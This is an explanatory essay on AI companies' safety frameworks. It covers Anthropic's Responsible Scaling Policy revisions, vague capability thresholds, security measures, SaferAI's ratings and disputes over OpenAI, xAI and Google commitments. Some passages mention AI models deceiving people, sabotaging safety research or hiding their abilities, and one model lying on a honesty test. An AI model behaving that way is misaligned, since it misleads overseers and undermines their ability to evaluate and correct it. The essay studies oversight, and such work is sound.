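A separate complaint was that Anthropic had dropped the promise, made in its 2023 policy, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported this on the day Claude Opus 4 came out.

Anthropic had already withdrawn this promise in version 2.1, seven weeks before the release. The company explained in the changelog that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. But the summary of version 2.1 on its website mentioned the new promise and not the one it replaced.

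An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated", and the company later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. That is a fair reply to the claim that Anthropic had nothing to test Claude Opus 4 against when it ruled out ASL-4. But it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because the original promise also covered the tests that would give warning of ASL-4, and Anthropic had not yet set out the ASL-4 safeguards in detail. For weapons, it said only that it planned to add more information later.

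One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article asked whether the precautionary label meant that Anthropic hadn't technically broken the promise. If nobody had established that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3, perhaps the company hadn't yet reached that level. This defence works for the short version of the promise. The 2023 policy also had a more detailed version, which required the ASL-4 tests before Anthropic continued training a model that had triggered its ASL-3 tests. The defence is weaker there, because a model could trigger the ASL-3 tests without Anthropic determining that it was dangerous. But Anthropic had withdrawn the promise by May 2025, so it changed a commitment rather than breaking one still in force.

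The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could update its policy at any time, citing a defined process. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The same two people decide whether a model needs ASL-3 and whether the company's safeguards meet that standard. The board is a check on them, but it is part of the company.

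### What the policy did for security

In his February 2026 post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky credited the old version of the policy with prompting a "concerted effort" across Anthropic to reach ASL-3 security. He wrote that the effort had centered on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. The weights are very large files, so copying them out under such a limit would take a long time, and the unusual traffic could reveal the theft. Anthropic described its first version of these limits as preliminary.

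Karnofsky works for Anthropic, but the company's public documents partly support him. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding list of planned ASL-3 security measures, including approval by several people for access to weights, a block on unapproved software and decoys to catch intruders. Its May 2025 report lists all three as in place. By then 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or related tasks, just inside the 5 to 10 per cent that the policy called for. It is hard to know how much of this Anthropic would have done anyway to protect a valuable product, but the policy at least gave it a list of measures and a deadline.

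Greenblatt found the amendment because Anthropic publishes its old policies and explains its changes, and he gave the company credit for that. In October 2024, Anthropic had also disclosed several small lapses that few outsiders could have discovered, including a round of tests that finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic elicitation techniques.

Greenblatt thought that the other companies' security commitments were worse. Stein-Perlman's comparison in AI Lab Watch suggests the same. He believed that current models needed SL3 security on the RAND scale, because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. Anthropic claimed to be highly protected against organized cybercriminals and corporate spies. He wrote that this would be adequate if true, but he doubted it because the claim excluded insiders.

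OpenAI said only that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and Stein-Perlman guessed that OpenAI's security was slightly above SL2. He found Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 entirely believable but thought that level was too low. He called xAI's claim to be secure against a motivated non-state attacker "very implausible". He noted that on the day xAI made the claim, news broke that the company had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok.

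Anthropic attracted the most detailed criticism partly because it had published the most detailed standard. OpenAI, for example, had never published a list of attackers that it could be accused of narrowing. Anthropic was the only one of the four that said it intended to protect future models against theft by governments, though Stein-Perlman did not think it was on track to do so in time.

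## Are the thresholds too vague for a determination to be proved wrong?

Like Anthropic's rule on insiders, the capability thresholds are loosely worded, which leaves each company to decide what counts as reaching them. The argument that this makes determinations uncheckable runs as follows:

1. A framework requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a threshold or, in Anthropic's case, when the company cannot rule that out.
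2. The threshold is a description, such as being able to "significantly help" a novice make a weapon. No test score or other measurable condition goes with it.
3. The company therefore decides what its test results mean, often after seeing them.
4. Whatever the results are, they don't contradict the company's conclusion.
5. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the company followed its rule, either from a decision to add safeguards or from a decision to leave them off.

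The three watchdogs' objections amount to saying that no evidence could prove the determinations wrong, though none of them seems to have called the determinations "unfalsifiable". Stein-Perlman came close when he complained that companies rarely said what result would have changed their conclusion.

### SaferAI's evidence

When Anthropic published the second version of its policy in October 2024, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI objected that the company had replaced precise definitions with descriptions. Under the first version, a model counted as showing early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own if it succeeded at 50 per cent of a listed set of tasks. Under the second, the test was whether a model could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up AI development. Papadatos had expected the policy to become more specific over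 time, and he feared that Anthropic could change the standard as its models improved.

Anthropic gave its reasons in a changelog reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It said that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or be too strict, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The old policy was also less exact than Papadatos suggested, since another passage treated the listed tasks as examples. Still, a reader of the first version could compare a score with the 50 per cent threshold.

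In July 2025 SaferAI rated the companies' frameworks. Anthropic came first with 35 per cent, OpenAI second with 33, and no company did better than "weak". In Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), Siméon Campos said that writing plans down had been a big step for many companies, but many plans were still far from adequate. Google DeepMind objected that the ratings left out some of its safety work.

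SaferAI set out its method that December in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The paper graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0 per cent on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50 for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 for an exemplary one. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 for Anthropic, with a median of 18.

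All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but not what probability of such harm it would accept. Eight of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less on giving numerical thresholds. Anthropic's scores show where its policy was specific:

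| What the framework should contain | Anthropic | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| How often the company will test its models | 100% | 100% |
| Outside review of whether it follows the framework | 75% | 90% |
| How it will draw out a model's full ability | 75% | 90% |
| A description of the capability thresholds | 50% | 50% |
| A description of adequate safeguards against misuse | 50% | 75% |
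| Proof that those safeguards are adequate | 25% | 25% |

Anthropic was much more specific about when it would test and who would check its procedures than about what result would count as dangerous.

These scores measure written commitments, not conduct. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that a company could score well with a clear threshold set far too high, or with promises it didn't keep, such as the one xAI broke by releasing Grok 4 without a model card. Scores also depend heavily on what is graded. SaferAI gave Meta (21 per cent) and Google DeepMind (20) almost the same score, whereas AI Lab Watch, which looked at a wider range of safety work, gave them 5 and 20.

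There are also smaller reasons for caution. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, and some figures in the paper's text differ from its tables by a few points. The finding that no company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards is also hard to reconcile with xAI's one-in-twenty limit on answering restricted questions. But the broad result holds up that most thresholds have no measurable condition, as the argument assumes.

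### Too vague or too high?

In a July 2025 article for The Midas Project, Kelly complained that Anthropic's next thresholds were too high and that the policy's language was unclear. A threshold can have either fault without the other, and the two need different remedies.

A threshold can be too vague to check or too high to trigger safeguards in time, and fixing one problem doesn't fix the other. Anthropic's upper threshold for AI research was fairly definite. As GovAI described it, a model reached that threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. A reader can still object that the strictest safeguards would arrive too late. The threshold for helping novices with biological weapons was low enough that companies worried about reaching it in 2025, but the word "significantly" in it could mean almost anything.

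### What could prove a company wrong?

The argument is strongest against the precautionary activations. When a company says "we cannot rule it out", it is making a claim about its own evidence. It risks very little by saying this, because a critic could refute it only by showing that the evidence did rule out the model having reached the threshold.

Evidence can count against the claim that Claude Sonnet 4 is below the threshold. If most novices given Sonnet 4 had completed the work in a laboratory trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran, while almost nobody in the internet-only group did, Anthropic could not plausibly have replied that this wasn't significant help. A vague word still has clear cases at either end, but the companies' models were somewhere in the middle, where reasonable people can read the same results differently.

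Anthropic's burden of proof should have helped there, because unclear results lead to more protection under it. But Anthropic also decides what counts as "sufficiently" far below a threshold, and it cleared Sonnet 4 despite virology scores that were marked for further evaluation under its own scheme.

So the fourth step of the argument is too strong logically, though often right in practice. Evidence could contradict a determination that a model is below a threshold, but outsiders rarely have that evidence, and a good trial takes months. Anthropic has noted that more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

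### How much does an activation prove?

Even a correct activation may be weak evidence that the framework binds the company, because the company might have added the safeguards without one. Suppose a reader initially gives equal odds to the framework binding the company and to the company doing as it pleases. If a bound company would take some step with probability *a*, and an unbound one with probability *b*, seeing the step should move the reader's confidence that the framework binds from 50 per cent to *a* / (*a* + *b*). The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

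| What the company does | Chance if the framework binds | Chance if it doesn't | Reader's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds some safeguards at modest cost | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| Adds strong safeguards that need a company-wide effort | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Delays a major release for months | 50% | 5% | 91% |

There are reasons to put the 2025 activations near the top row. xAI filtered biological questions without having a biological capability threshold, and before Anthropic had the final test results, it had already decided to protect its next leading model. A company also has ordinary reasons, such as protecting its reputation, not to help anyone make a weapon.

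Karnofsky's account supports the middle row for Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he wrote that the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like its policy. The classifiers had to work inside production systems, and staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, decide who could have an exemption, and get the companies that resell Claude to run the same filters. Many of the people involved had other priorities, but they cooperated because the goal was public and the leadership backed it. Karnofsky helped to design the policy, so he isn't a neutral witness, but he was unsure whether the result had been worth the effort. If he is right, the policy made the safeguards stronger even if the vague threshold had little effect on which model got them.

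### Would precise rules help?

Three disputes that The Midas Project took up in 2026 suggest that precise rules would help outsiders notice a problem but would do less to make a company comply.

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February. The system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, described this as the first launch OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold, so "activating the associated safeguards" was again a precaution. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards its framework required against misalignment, in which a model might deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities. It argued that this broke SB 53, a California law requiring large AI developers to publish and follow safety frameworks.

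OpenAI told Fortune that The Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (*OpenAI violated California's AI safety law*, 2026). OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combines high cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without help. It explained this in the report it released with the model. But the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was almost ten months old by then, so OpenAI had had plenty of time to fix the text before releasing the model.

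Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. So on OpenAI's reading, the safeguards depended on a condition that nobody could show the model had met. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the original wording was unambiguous. The system card shows that OpenAI treated the model as High, but not which safeguards should have followed.

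xAI had a precise rule. As Gallagher described it, the company's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replied that an AI system acting on its own may be more dangerous if it is dishonest, and noted that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit at 49 per cent.

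The numeric threshold helped here because 71.9 was clearly above the limit of 50, and xAI had to defend an exception in public. But the company could still decide which models the rule covered. A precise limit also needs an equally precise scope and enforcement by someone other than the company.

Google's case shows that a rule can clearly apply even when it doesn't include a number. The company had promised new risk evaluations after any "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told The Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then said it had done more. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, and Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new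 model all along.

Companies can also remove a precise rule. Stelling and colleagues noted that xAI dropped specific capability thresholds between its draft and final frameworks, and that Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. One version of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling in the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration, but the next version referred only to "substantially accelerating" progress. Neither company clearly justified the changes.

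SB 53 may give companies another reason to be vague. A company can now be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so a specific promise carries a legal risk that a vague one doesn't. The fine is tiny for companies of this size, but a public finding that one had broken the law would probably hurt more. Gallagher pointed out that the separate document Anthropic wrote to comply with the law defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them.

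### What Anthropic conceded

When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it accepted much of the criticism. It had found its capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but a company's case is weak when it isn't sure whether its own model is dangerous.

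Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a second problem was the "enormous amount of pressure" he felt to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the abilities that would put them at the next thresholds. People understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers once models reached those thresholds. He thought Anthropic could achieve this in time only by pausing development, possibly for years, or by doing something nearly as drastic, so declaring that a model had reached one of the thresholds could do the company great damage. He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

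That may be true, but vague thresholds make it hard for outsiders to confirm. A company under pressure to reach one answer needs a rule that limits its discretion, and Anthropic's rule left it a great deal. But Karnofsky was writing about later thresholds, which require much more expensive safeguards. Anthropic could afford the ASL-3 safeguards, so it was probably under less pressure to clear Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

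Companies don't always give in to pressure. According to LobsterBlog's *The Threshold Was the Mirror* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that its coming model Astra might have crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High, and paused internal work on it that didn't meet new security requirements. A pause sets a company back more than a filter does, so this is better evidence of a working framework than the 2025 activations. The threshold was also easier to test than a biological one, because researchers can safely test whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help.

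### Risk reports instead of if-then rules

Version 3.0 dropped the implied promise to pause if Anthropic could not meet its safeguards. The company instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Karnofsky argued that staff will find it easier to be honest when a frank conclusion doesn't automatically trigger a drastic penalty. He also expected outsiders to compare the quality of companies' reports, which would put pressure on all of them.

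Critics answered that this requires more trust in Anthropic just after it had withdrawn a promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, said the main point was that Anthropic would no longer refuse to release a potentially unsafe model if another company had released one first. GovAI noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. GovAI's researchers still took a fairly favorable view, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep.

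Karnofsky's argument about the drastic penalty is persuasive, but companies still have other reasons to play down a risk. A company that reports a serious danger and releases the model anyway still faces embarrassment and perhaps regulation. Proving a company wrong about whether a model has crossed a threshold also achieves less if less depends on the answer.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, most recently in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The threshold for known chemical and biological weapons still depends on the words "significantly help". Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed its thresholds. The threshold for novel weapons is more detailed. A model reaches it if it lets a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

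The threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to be precise. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress at least doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example, if progress normally multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. But in July the company had to clarify that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly sped up research while other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

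Outside review could make up for some of this vagueness, since reviewers can challenge the reasoning even without a number to check, as the reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 did. But Anthropic is required to commission a full review only if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report omits important information. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request one. Separately, about once a year, outsiders check whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.
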